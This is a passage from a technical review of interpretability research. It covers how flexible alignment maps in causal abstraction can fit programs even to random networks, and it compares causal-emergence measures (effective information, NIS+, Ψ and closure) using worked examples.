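They compared three families of maps. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and searches for groups of them. The next contains the orthogonal matrices of ordinary distributed alignment search. The most flexible consists of reversible neural networks, which researchers can make more complex by adding or widening layers. Unless stated otherwise, all IIA values below are for swaps not used to train the map.

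The first task was hierarchical equality, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With orthogonal maps, the two equality relations were much easier to find in the early layers than in the third. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to 1 in every layer, so the difference that had seemed to show where the network holds the relations disappeared. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

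For one program, however, IIA for the identity of the first object stayed near 0.5 with all three families. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 swaps reached over 0.99 on those swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million never got above 0.55, even on its training data. The map was probably too small to memorise that many cases, so the theorem's φ can exist without being learnable in practice.

Sutter and colleagues then studied language models on a task called indirect object identification. For example, given "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". The proposed program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, and it outputs the other name. Guessing between the two names gives an accuracy of 0.5. The models had between 31 and 410 million parameters and came from the Pythia family,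 which has published checkpoints from throughout training.

Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. They also aligned the program, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. This is possible because IIA measures the model's answers after a swap, and the map can steer those answers to the ones the program predicts. The map cannot correct the model's ordinary answers, because applying φ and then φ⁻¹ without a swap changes nothing.

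As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a high score. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The scores of simpler maps also gradually caught up with those of more complex maps when the equality network was trained.

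These results create what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow arbitrary maps, they will find any variable in any network.

### Several explanations without complicated maps

Simple maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The paper tried only two candidate programs and looked only at groups of neurons, without any learned rotation. Both programs reached an IIA of 1, each at several places in the network.

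They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then asking what the neurons in each part stand for. Many parts computed XOR perfectly, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

XOR has only four inputs, so each variable has only 16 combinations of a base and a source, and coincidences are likely to be common. Larger tasks allow far more tests. But the example shows that an IIA of 1 for one program is no evidence against another, even if the researcher tests every possible swap. To claim that a network runs one program rather than another, a researcher has to test both.

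Whether two incompatible explanations of the same mechanism are a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. The incompatibility is a greater problem for someone who wants to understand how the network works, and for that purpose Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence that must agree.

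### Illusions with linear maps

A linear map can also connect two unrelated parts of a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron whose activation is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before, and gender plays no part in its choice of verb.

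Suppose that the model stores grammatical number along another direction, with −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural, and that it produces "are" when this value is positive. The state for "the man next to the counter" is (−1, −0.5), and the state for "the woman next to the counter" is (1, −0.5). If a researcher replaces only the man's component along the diagonal between the two directions with the woman's, the man's state moves by (1, 1) to (0, 0.5). The model then continues with "are", which makes it look as if gender controls the number of the verb.

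The paper uses the term "parasite feature" for a combination of a direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated direction that steers the output. Distributed alignment search found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Researchers had already disagreed about a similar case. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which the steering direction is dormant, meaning that it stays at zero on ordinary inputs and affects the output only when an intervention activates it. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention may legitimately use directions that normally have no effect. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions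 depends on how causality is defined.

The reply is convincing if the claim is only that setting the variable controls the output, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the network uses the variable on ordinary inputs. In the example, deleting the gender neuron wouldn't change any answers. Real models are harder to judge, because a direction that happens to separate the inputs is rarely completely inert.

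### Allowing only linear maps

The most common response to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. A circular feature such as the day of the week fits this assumption, because a rotation can give the variable two coordinates instead of one.

Sutter and colleagues tested this restriction on networks whose program they knew. Each input was three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was yes if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One program, "And-Or-And", checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The other, "And-Or", checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, and answers yes if both checks succeed. They trained some networks to carry the variables of And-Or-And in the second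 layer and others to carry those of And-Or.

With linear maps, the program a network had been trained to run reached an IIA of about 1, while the other program reached only about 0.75 in the And-Or-And networks and 0.65 in the And-Or networks. With non-linear maps, both programs scored close to 1 in both kinds of network, so the right program could be identified only when the maps were restricted to linear ones. The test favoured linear maps, however, because the training had put each variable in its own group of neurons. It doesn't show what would happen if the network had developed a non-linear code.

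Sun and Toneva (2026) provide a different kind of support in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and produced 100 transformers for each. They scored how hard it was to tell two programs' networks apart, based on how well a linear transformation could map one network's activations to another's. Pairs that shared a program scored high. Different programs that sorted the list averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with programs that counted duplicates. Linear comparisons therefore carried a good deal of information about the underlying procedure, even though the method used no description of the procedures.

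It is uncertain how often the linear assumption fails. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol's position in the length of a vector rather than in its direction. They know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but most searches in such models have used linear methods, which would not have found one. When a linear search fails, the variable may be absent or stored in some other way. A successful search is evidence that the variable is present in linear form, but it needs further checks because of parasite features.

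### Charging for complexity and using random networks

A researcher can demand more evidence for complicated maps rather than forbid them. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem earlier, because a large probe can memorise the answers. Some plotted a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and others measured how long a description they needed to reproduce the variable with the probe's help.

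The Pythia results show why such a curve is more useful than a single score. The eight-layer map succeeded at every point in training, so we can't tell from its success what the model has learned, but the simplest map that succeeds changes during training. This approach requires a sensible measure of complexity, however. The number of layers in a reversible network is one choice, and another architecture might rank the variables differently. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much extra IIA justifies an extra layer, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled the corresponding question for probes.

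The random-network control that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used with distributed alignment search doesn't require such a rule. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the eight-layer map fails this control and the linear map passes.

A random network lacks the program, but it can also differ from the trained one in other ways, which complicates the comparison. The two smallest Pythia models had lower IIA after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training the activations of these models bunch together in a few directions, which makes information about the input harder for the map to extract. A difference between trained and random networks can therefore reflect how accessible the information is. The comparison is good at exposing a search that is too powerful, but passing it does not establish that the proposed program is right.

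### Testing on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on sufficiently different ones. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps remained perfect and linear maps did reasonably well. The maps' earlier success on the random model therefore seems to have depended on familiar names.

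This is the best evidence that a flexible map can find something real, and it shows that an ordinary held-out test can be far too easy. The researcher has to decide which differences between inputs should not matter, such as the choice of names, and then vary them between training and testing.

A map that generalises to new inputs has not just memorised its training data, but it can still have learned a general way of computing the answer that the network itself doesn't use. The equality tasks used freshly drawn random vectors as objects, so the test objects were new. Non-linear maps still exceeded 80% IIA on random networks, and they still fitted the wrong program to networks trained to run a different one.

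### Implementation and explanation

Philosophers have debated when a physical system implements a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if almost any mapping is allowed, it becomes trivial to say that a system implements a computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem on alignment maps as an even stronger triviality argument, because its mappings meet causal requirements of this kind.

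They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality that has two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ records the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ = D₂, so an invertible map can turn (D₁, D₂) into two new variables, "first pair matches" and "second pair matches". Under this map, the circuit implements the program that compares the two relations. Setting "second pair matches" to true then means rewiring D₂ so that it always equals D₁.

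One could exclude such cases by allowing only natural mappings, or by requiring independent evidence of what each part represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider both options but accept the permissive definition, because an experimenter can use the mapping to control the system. They restrict what counts as a good *explanation* instead, which they argue should also predict what the system will do on new kinds of input or after further training. If a child who can compare shapes and faces uses a general notion of sameness, for example, the same procedure should work when the faces are replaced by arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task. For instance, changing the currency should make no difference in a task about whether a price lies between two numbers.

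They are also somewhat reassured that the mappings are hard to find in practice, saying that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for the program that stores the first object, but maps of the same kind were easy to learn for several other programs, including on random networks.

Their position makes "the network implements this program" a weak statement by design. The explanation's value then depends on how widely the program's predictions hold, which is a more demanding version of the test on new inputs. To apply this standard, the researcher must be able to say which new situations the explanation should cover. Someone studying a single fixed behaviour would have no reason to prefer the natural description of the circuit to the contrived one.

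### The map is part of the claim

Because the result depends so heavily on φ, a claim about a macro-variable is incomplete unless it names the family of maps that the search allowed. The claim that the first layer carries both equality relations under some rotation is informative, because the same search fails on a small random network. The claim becomes almost uninformative if the map can be a reversible network, because a random layer can then pass too.

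This also applies when a method learns the macro-variable instead of taking it from a program written by a human. If a layer preserves all the information about the input, a sufficiently flexible encoder can use that layer to compute any function of the input, including functions that the network never computes. An information score for the resulting variable may then describe the encoder more than the network. Further assumptions can sometimes make the learned variables unique, but any claim about the network then depends on those assumptions.

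Methods that choose variables by an information score have one advantage over distributed alignment search. If the score ignores the outcomes of interchange interventions, the search cannot tune the map to make those interventions produce the desired answers. The interventions can then serve as an independent test of the variables, provided that the researcher doesn't train another flexible map to carry them out.

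## Choosing the scale with the highest effective information

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two co-authors proposed a theory of causal emergence based on effective information (EI). According to the theory, a macro-description can have stronger causal relationships than the micro-description it comes from, and the best scale is the one with the highest EI.

### Determinism and degeneracy

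Take a system with n possible states that moves from one state to another at each time step. Its transition matrix has a row for each current state, listing the probability of every possible next state. To calculate EI, one sets the current state uniformly at random by intervention and takes the mutual information between that state and the next one:

EI = I(X_t ; X_t+1), with do(X_t ~ uniform)

This equals the average divergence of a row from the mean of all rows:

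EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(row i ‖ mean row)

Effective information (EI) is zero if every state has the same effect. For a system with n states, it reaches its maximum of log₂ n bits if each state leads with certainty to a different next state. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that EI depends only on the transition matrix, while ordinary mutual information also depends on how often each state occurs.

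Two things lower EI: noise, which makes the effect of a state uncertain, and overlap, which makes different states lead to the same place. Determinism measures the absence of noise, and degeneracy measures the amount of overlap:

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the mean row) / log₂ n

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) shows how they combine:

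EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Merging states reduces log₂ n, so a macro-description has a higher EI only if it removes enough noise or overlap to offset that reduction.

### A four-state example

The survey illustrates causal emergence with a four-state system. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves to one of those three states with equal probability, and from state 4 it stays in state 4. The rows of the transition matrix average to a uniform distribution, so degeneracy is 0. The first three rows each have an entropy of 1.58 bits and the fourth has none, which gives a determinism of 0.41 and an EI of 2 × 0.41 = 0.81 bits.

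Merging states 1 to 3 gives a system with two macro-states, each of which always transitions to itself. Determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0 and EI is 1 bit. This is causal emergence in Hoel's sense, because the macro-description has 0.19 bits more EI than the micro-description.

Overlap can produce the same result without noise. If states 1 to 3 all moved to state 1, determinism would be 1 and degeneracy 0.59. EI would again be 0.81 bits, and merging the three states would again raise it to 1 bit. This case matters more for ordinary neural networks because they are deterministic, so coarse-graining can only remove overlap.

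Some merges lower EI. The survey also describes a noisy network of four on-off elements with an EI of 1.15 bits. Grouping the elements into two pairs and merging each pair's states in one way raises EI to 1.55 bits, while merging them in another way lowers it to 0.18 bits.

In the four-state system, merging states 1 to 3 is harmless because they have identical effects. Suppose state 3 instead moves to state 4 with probability 0.1 and to each of states 1 to 3 with probability 0.3. The usual rule for a merged state's transitions averages its members' rows with equal weights, so the macro-state made of states 1 to 3 moves to state 4 with probability 1/30.

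| Description | EI of the original system | EI of the altered system |
|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| States 1 and 2 merged | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| States 1 and 3 merged | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| States 1 to 3 merged | 1.00 | 0.89 |

In the altered system, only states 1 and 2 have identical effects, but merging states 1, 2 and 3 gives the highest effective information. Even merging states 1 and 3, which have different effects, gives a higher value than merging states 1 and 2.

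The winning macro-state, which groups states 1, 2 and 3, fails the test of causal consistency. If an experimenter sets it by putting the system in state 1 or 2, the chance of reaching state 4 in the next step is zero. If the experimenter uses state 3, the chance is 10%. The macro-model predicts 3.3%, which is wrong in both cases. Someone who only watched the system would not notice the error, because after each step that stays within the group, the system is equally likely to be in any of the three states, so 3.3% is correct on average.

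### Ambiguous interventions

Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence* (2022) criticises the version of Hoel's theory in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) for allowing macro-variables of this kind. The main objection is that an intervention on such a variable is ambiguous, as is an intervention on total cholesterol. Averaging over the possible ways of setting the variable gives a definite number, but that number depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

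One reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper doubted that this was a serious problem, expecting that a merge of causes with opposing effects would lose causal power and so score low. The four-state system partly supports this. If state 3 moves to state 4 half the time, and otherwise to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the micro-description has the higher EI, at 0.70 bits against 0.65 for the merge of all three. But if state 3 moves to state 4 with probability 0.3, the merge still has the higher EI, at 0.76 bits against 0.69, because its lower noise outweighs the penalty for ambiguity.

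Eberhardt and Lee also object that coarse-graining does not commute with skipping a time step. Running the detailed system for two steps and then merging its states can give a different prediction from merging the states first and running the macro-model for two steps. Suppose that states 1 and 2 each move to states 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and that state 4 never changes. State 3 stays the same with probability 0.5, moves to states 1 and 2 with probability 0.2 each, and moves to state 4 with probability 0.1. If states 1 to 3 are merged and start out equally likely, the detailed system has a 7.2% chance of being in state 4 after two steps, but the macro-model predicts 6.6%. The macro-model assumes that the three merged states are equally likely at every step, although state 3 is more likely than the other two after the first step. Effective information (EI) is still higher for the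 macro-model, at 0.89 bits against 0.75 for the detailed system.

One could also accept ambiguous variables and keep track of what they lose. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) extends causal abstraction to such variables by moving the lost detail into the noise terms of the high-level model. In the four-state system, the noise would include which of the three states the system is in. The resulting predictions are averages, so they can be wrong for an experimenter who always uses state 3.

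### The uniform distribution

Eberhardt and Lee trace both problems to averaging and to the uniform distribution, which they call extraneous to the system. The uniform distribution also accounts for the gain in EI. In the original four-state system, a uniform distribution over micro-states puts the system in states 1 to 3 three quarters of the time, while a uniform distribution over the two macro-states puts it there only half of the time. If the macro-description kept the weights ¾ and ¼, it would have 0.81 bits of EI, the same as the micro-description. In the altered system with an exit probability of 0.1, those weights would give it 0.69 bits, fewer than the micro-description's 0.73.

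In general, merging states can never increase mutual information if the macro-distribution is a coarse-graining of the micro-distribution. According to a reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this criticism in 2017. The reviewer saw nothing wrong with using separate distributions, but thought doing so limits the theory to questions about a mechanism itself, rather than the activity a system actually displays.

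*A primer on causal emergence* (Hoel, 2021) answers Aaronson by comparing uniform interventions to a randomised A/B test, in which the experimenter decides how many people get each version. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) adds that tying the macro-distribution to the micro-distribution would have absurd consequences. For example, to measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter would have to weight the switch's positions by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each.

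The reply is convincing for a switch, which has two positions that anyone can set, but a hidden layer has no such natural list of options. A uniform distribution over activations is not uniform over their squares, so the result depends on how the activations are measured. Many of the randomly chosen states may also be ones that no input produces. In the small network that compares two pairs, independent random values almost always make h₁ and h₂ both positive, which no input does, so EI would mostly measure how the network responds to states that never occur in normal operation.

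### Causal emergence 2.0

Hoel's revised theory starts from two properties of a cause c and an effect e. Sufficiency is the probability of e given c, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of e when some other cause occurs instead of c. Determinism measures sufficiency in terms of entropy, and low degeneracy corresponds to high necessity. The new score can therefore take the form

determinism − degeneracy = EI / log₂ n

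Dividing EI by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, removes the penalty for having fewer states. Hoel shows the difference with eight states in two groups of four, where each state transitions at random to a state in its own group. The micro-description and the description with two macro-states both have an EI of 1 bit, so there is no emergence under the old theory. The normalized score rises from 0.33 for the micro-description to 1 for the macro-description.

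Hoel reports that such gains appear even when both descriptions use the observed distribution, which answers the complaint that the theory depends on uniform interventions. In the eight-state system, however, the mutual information is 1 bit at both scales under the observed distribution too. The score rises only because that bit is divided by log₂ 2 = 1 for the macro-description and by log₂ 8 = 3 for the micro-description. The higher score does reflect the fact that the macro-states predict each other perfectly, but the macro-description carries no additional information.

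The revised theory also no longer selects a single best scale. It uses a path of increasingly coarse descriptions, starting from the micro-description, and measures how much each one adds to the score. A system can then have several scales that matter, as a computer has circuits, machine code and an operating system.

The change most relevant to ambiguity is a filter that discards any coarse-graining whose predictions differ at all from those of the micro-description. Hoel tests each candidate by starting the system in every possible state and following both descriptions for five steps. In the altered four-state system, the filter removes the merge of states 1 to 3 and keeps the merge of states 1 and 2, which scores 0.50 against 0.37 for the micro-description. Without the filter, the new score would favour the wrong merge even more strongly than EI does, because merging states 1 to 3 scores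 0.89.

The consistency filter cannot replace the score, though, because a description that collapses all states into one is perfectly consistent, as Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*. They therefore treat whether a coarse-graining is admissible and whether it brings an improvement as separate conditions. Hoel likewise argues that consistency shows only that a macro-description is an accurate compression, not whether it adds to the system's causal workings.

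An exact filter suits small systems with known probabilities. In a trained network, two activation patterns will rarely have exactly the same effect, so a researcher would have to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate, and that decision could matter as much as the choice of score.

### Too many partitions

To find the best coarse-graining with certainty, one has to score every way of dividing the states into groups. Four states have 15 such partitions. Three on-off neurons have eight joint states, which have 4,140 partitions (Jansma and Hoel, 2025, *Engineering Emergence*). Four neurons have 16 joint states and more than 10 billion partitions.

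Jansma and Hoel extend the revised theory from a single path to all partitions. They keep a partition only if its score exceeds the best score among the finer partitions that lead to it. In a system of six states, the micro-description scores 0.63. Grouping the states into suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while a different division into three groups lowers it to 0.13. The partitions they keep form a hierarchy, which can be concentrated near the coarse end, near the fine end or in between.

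They calculate this exactly for systems of eight states and propose a branching greedy search for larger ones. Hoel describes another shortcut, which estimates the possible gain from the singular values of the transition matrix. This avoids searching over partitions but still needs the full matrix, which would have about a million rows and a million columns for 20 on-off neurons.

### Learning the coarse-graining from data

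*Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) trains a neural network to do the coarse-graining, so it doesn't have to list partitions. It also requires the macro-description to predict the micro-state precisely. Yang, Wang and colleagues developed the method into Neural Information Squeezer Plus (NIS+) in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023), partly to answer Eberhardt and Lee.

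NIS+ learns from a recorded series of micro-states x_t. An encoder turns each micro-state into a macro-state y_t with a chosen number of dimensions. A second function, f, predicts the next macro-state, and a decoder turns this prediction into a predicted micro-state x̂_t+1. The aim is to

maximise EI(f), subject to ‖x̂_t+1 − x_t+1‖ < ε

The limit ε on the prediction error rules out a trivial solution described in the survey, in which the encoder maps every micro-state to the same macro-state and f leaves every macro-state unchanged. This solution would have high EI because EI is calculated by applying f to a uniform distribution over macro-states, even though the encoder produces only one of them.

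Continuous variables create another difficulty because their EI depends on the range of the interventions and tends to grow with the number of dimensions. Researchers who calculated EI for neural networks found that this gave micro-descriptions unreasonably high values. NIS+ therefore maximises EI per dimension, and the range cancels out when scales are compared.

NIS+ uses recorded data and never intervenes on the system. It gives more weight to examples with rare macro-states, so that all macro-states count about equally, and trains another network to recover y_t from y_t+1. The more accurately that network does this, the higher the EI. The reweighting can replace an intervention only if the recordings cover the relevant states and no hidden variable affects the system. Yang and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables.

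One experiment simulated an epidemic with two macro-variables, the shares of healthy and infected people. Two noisy copies of each gave four micro-variables. NIS+ recovered the epidemic's dynamics more accurately than the earlier version, especially where training data were sparse. It also predicted ten steps ahead better than the alternatives tested, even when the training data excluded all cases in which a third or fewer of the people were healthy. This shows that the method can find macro-variables that were built into the data. Other experiments applied NIS+ to simulated bird flocks, the Game of Life and brain scans of 830 people watching a film, but none used the activations of a trained network.

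The constraint makes ambiguous variables less likely without excluding them. It limits the error on recorded data, and in the altered four-state system the bad merge is correct on average when nobody intervenes, so a loose enough limit would allow that merge. Yang and colleagues allowed an average error of 0.3 standard deviations. The encoder is also very flexible, since it is a reversible neural network followed by a step that drops some coordinates. Sutter and colleagues used reversible networks to fit programs to untrained language models, so a result on a trained network would need a comparison with an untrained one.

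### Effective information in deep networks

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, measured EI in small trained networks. They treated the activations of one layer as the current state and those of the next layer as the next state. The measurement for a pair of layers works as follows:

1. Overwrite every neuron in the first layer with an independent random value.
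2. Compute the activations of the second layer.
3. Repeat this many times, 10 million in their main experiments.
4. Divide the range of each neuron into bins, and calculate the mutual information between the binned states of the two layers.

The procedure uses no training or test data. For a single connection, EI rises with the weight up to a peak and then falls, because a large weight pushes the receiving neuron to the end of its range, where it no longer responds to small changes. With a sigmoid activation function, the peak is at a weight of about 2.72. The largest weights in a network therefore don't always have the strongest causal influence by this measure.

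Since these networks have no noise, Marrow and colleagues replaced determinism with sensitivity, the sum of the information that each connection would carry on its own. They then defined degeneracy as the information lost because connections overlap:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

Each layer is a point on the causal plane, whose axes are sensitivity and degeneracy. A layer's effective information (EI) rises with its sensitivity and falls with its degeneracy. If both increase by the same amount, EI stays the same.

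One set of networks classified iris flowers into three species from four measurements, using two hidden layers of five neurons each. Another classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. To keep the calculation feasible, the researchers shrank the images from 28 × 28 to 5 × 5 pixels and kept only the digits 0 to 4. These networks had 25 inputs, two hidden layers of six neurons each and five outputs. The researchers trained each kind three times from different random weights.

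EI changed most when the networks were learning fastest, and stayed roughly flat once they began to overfit. In many layers, particularly hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy rose later. The layers of the digit networks moved further apart on the plane than those of the flower networks. Adding redundant hidden layers to a digit network did not change its accuracy, and the added layers hardly moved.

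Marrow and colleagues suggested that layers become different from each other to suit the task, and that this may help networks generalise. The evidence is thin, consisting of visual comparisons from three runs on each of two tasks. The digit networks were also larger, so the difference between the tasks may partly reflect size. The study does show that EI responds to learning. But they measured EI only between whole layers of individual neurons and did not search for macro-variables, so the study does not show causal emergence in a trained network.

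Measured effective information (EI) also depends on the number of bins. A connection that copies a value exactly carries 3 bits with 8 equal bins and 6 bits with 64. Marrow and colleagues found that the curve for a single connection kept its shape when they changed the number of bins, so comparisons that use the same number are still informative. But more bins require more samples. With 8 bins, their estimates of EI settled within 10 million samples for layers of up to six neurons. Six neurons have 262,144 joint states, while a BERT layer with 768 activations would have more than 10⁶⁹³ with the same bins.

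### Little later work on trained networks

Few later studies seem to have measured EI in trained networks. Several examined related questions in networks that show grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after the network has memorised its training data. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that EI should be low while a memorising mechanism competes with a general one, and higher once the general one dominates. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) studied networks trained on modular arithmetic, but used O-information, which measures whether neurons mostly repeat each other's information or carry information jointly. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked Ψ instead of EI as recurrent networks trained.

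Hoel's 2025 paper still lists the multiscale structure of deep networks as a future application of the theory and cites the 2020 study as earlier evidence that EI changes with learning.

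## Macro-variables that predict their own future

Calculating effective information requires setting a system's states at random. Two other objectives work with recordings of a system running normally, and both use how well a macro-variable predicts its own next value. The measure Ψ compares this with how well each micro-variable alone predicts that value, while closure compares it with how well the complete micro-state does.

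### The whole minus the sum of the parts

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, defined Ψ for a macro-variable V, a function of n micro-variables X₁ to Xₙ:

Ψ = I(V_t ; V_t+1) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,t ; V_t+1)

The first term is the information that V carries about its own next value. The second term sums the information that each micro-variable individually carries about that value.

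Suppose a system consists of two bits, whose parity is even if they are equal and odd if they differ. At each step the system moves to one of the two states with its current parity, chosen with equal probability, so from (0, 0) it moves to (0, 0) or (1, 1). The present parity determines the next parity, so if all four states are equally likely, it gives 1 bit of information about the next parity. Each of the system's bits alone gives no information about the next parity. Subtracting the information from the individual bits gives Ψ = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 for parity.

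A framework called partial information decomposition explains why a positive value is informative. It splits what two variables tell about a third, Y, into four amounts. Redundancy (Red) is what both variables carry, each has some unique information (U₁ and U₂), and synergy (Syn) is what they carry only in combination:

I(X₁, X₂ ; Y) = Red + U₁ + U₂ + Syn

X₁ alone provides Red + U₁ of information about V's future, and X₂ alone provides Red + U₂. Adding these counts the redundancy twice and leaves out the synergy, so the information X₁ and X₂ provide jointly, minus this sum, is Syn − Red. Because V is a function of X₁ and X₂, it cannot provide more information about its future than they do jointly. Ψ is therefore at most Syn − Red, so if Ψ is positive, Syn must be positive too.

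Rosas and colleagues call a macro-variable causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. They proved that a positive Ψ is sufficient for this in systems of any size. When the data come only from observation, they use "causal" in a weak sense, to mean predictive, as in Granger causality.

### Redundancy and its corrections

Suppose that 500 neurons all store the same bit, which never changes. The bit is a good macro-variable because it predicts its own future, and if someone sets all the neurons to 1, they stay at 1. It carries 1 bit of information about its next value, but so does each neuron, so Ψ = 1 − 500 = −499.

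A negative Ψ is therefore inconclusive. Rosas and colleagues found an example of this in a simulated flock of ten birds, using the centre of the flock as V. When the birds did not try to avoid each other, they circled together, and the centre was easy to predict. But Ψ was negative because the individual birds carried a lot of overlapping information about the centre's future position. At intermediate levels of avoidance, Ψ was positive.

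Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the redundancy back in stages. Their first-order correction is

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) × R

where R is the information about V_t+1 that all n micro-variables share. The sum in Ψ subtracts this information n times, and the correction returns the n − 1 extra copies. There is no agreed formula for R. In their examples, Sas and colleagues used the smallest amount that any single micro-variable carries about V_t+1. For the copied bit, R is 1 and Ψ₁ = −499 + 499 = 0.

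The correction matters more when the copies are noisy. Suppose that at each step all 500 neurons copy the majority value from the step before, each with an independent 10% chance of error. The majority carries almost exactly 1 bit about its own future, and each neuron carries 0.53 bits about it. Ψ is −264.5, which suggests nothing of interest, but Ψ₁ is 0.47 because the majority predicts its own future better than any one neuron does.

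This correction fails if even one neuron is irrelevant. If a 501st neuron contains pure noise, no information is common to all the neurons, so R is 0 and Ψ₁ returns to −264.5. The second-order correction also uses every group that leaves out one neuron, which brings the value back to 0.47. With two noise neurons, the second-order correction fails too, and the next one has to use the roughly 126,000 groups that leave out two neurons. Sas and colleagues present this as an adjustable trade-off between sensitivity and computing time.

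Even a complete correction would give the 500 exact copies a score of 0. This is correct under the definition of emergence, because a variable that one neuron fully determines can't carry information that no single neuron has. But a search for high Ψ will therefore miss any variable that a network stores redundantly, however well it predicts and controls the network.

### What a positive score leaves open

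Ψ can be positive even when the parts don't interact. Suppose two neurons each store an independent random bit forever and never influence each other. Their parity also lasts forever, and neither neuron alone carries any information about it, so its Ψ is 1. Ten such neurons have 1,013 different parities of two or more bits, all with Ψ = 1. Each parity is also causally valid, since setting it now fixes its later value. A human reader would still learn more from the simpler description that there are ten bits and they persist.

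The score also depends on how the system is divided into parts. In the two-bit system that keeps its parity, one can describe each state by its parity and first bit instead of its two bits. The system is the same, but parity is now one of the parts, so its Ψ falls from 1 to 0. Rosas and colleagues accept this and treat emergence as relative to a chosen division into parts. This is awkward for neural networks, because a causal abstraction still holds after the layer is rotated, but the Ψ of its variables may change.

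A third limitation is that Ψ can miss variables that a system uses once and discards. Suppose the parity of two bits determines the next value of the first bit, while the second bit becomes a fresh coin flip. The current parity doesn't help predict the next parity, so Ψ is 0, even though the parity affects the first bit. Rosas and colleagues have a separate measure for effects of the whole on a single part, which is 1 in this case. Most intermediate variables in a layered network are also used once and discarded. In the small network that compares two pairs, the later layers use S, the variable for whether the first pair is equal, to compute the answer and don't have to preserve it. The next layer also has different neurons, so it isn't clear what the "next value" of S would be. Ψ is easier to apply to recurrent networks, in which the same neurons update at every time step.

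### Closure

In its one-step form, closure is the condition

I(X_t ; V_t+1 | V_t) = 0

The left-hand side is the information that the complete micro-state X_t gives about the next macro-state beyond what the present macro-state gives. If it is zero, knowing the micro-state does not improve the prediction. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines the condition for whole histories and for futures of any length, and compares closed macro-variables to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b but not on the details of the transistors that hold them.

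The following table compares Ψ with the size of the closure gap, meaning the left-hand side of the condition, both in bits.

| System | Macro-variable | Ψ | Closure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits that keep their parity | Parity | 1 | 0 |
| One lasting bit copied into 500 neurons | The bit | −499 | 0 |
| Two independent lasting bits | Their parity | 1 | 0 |
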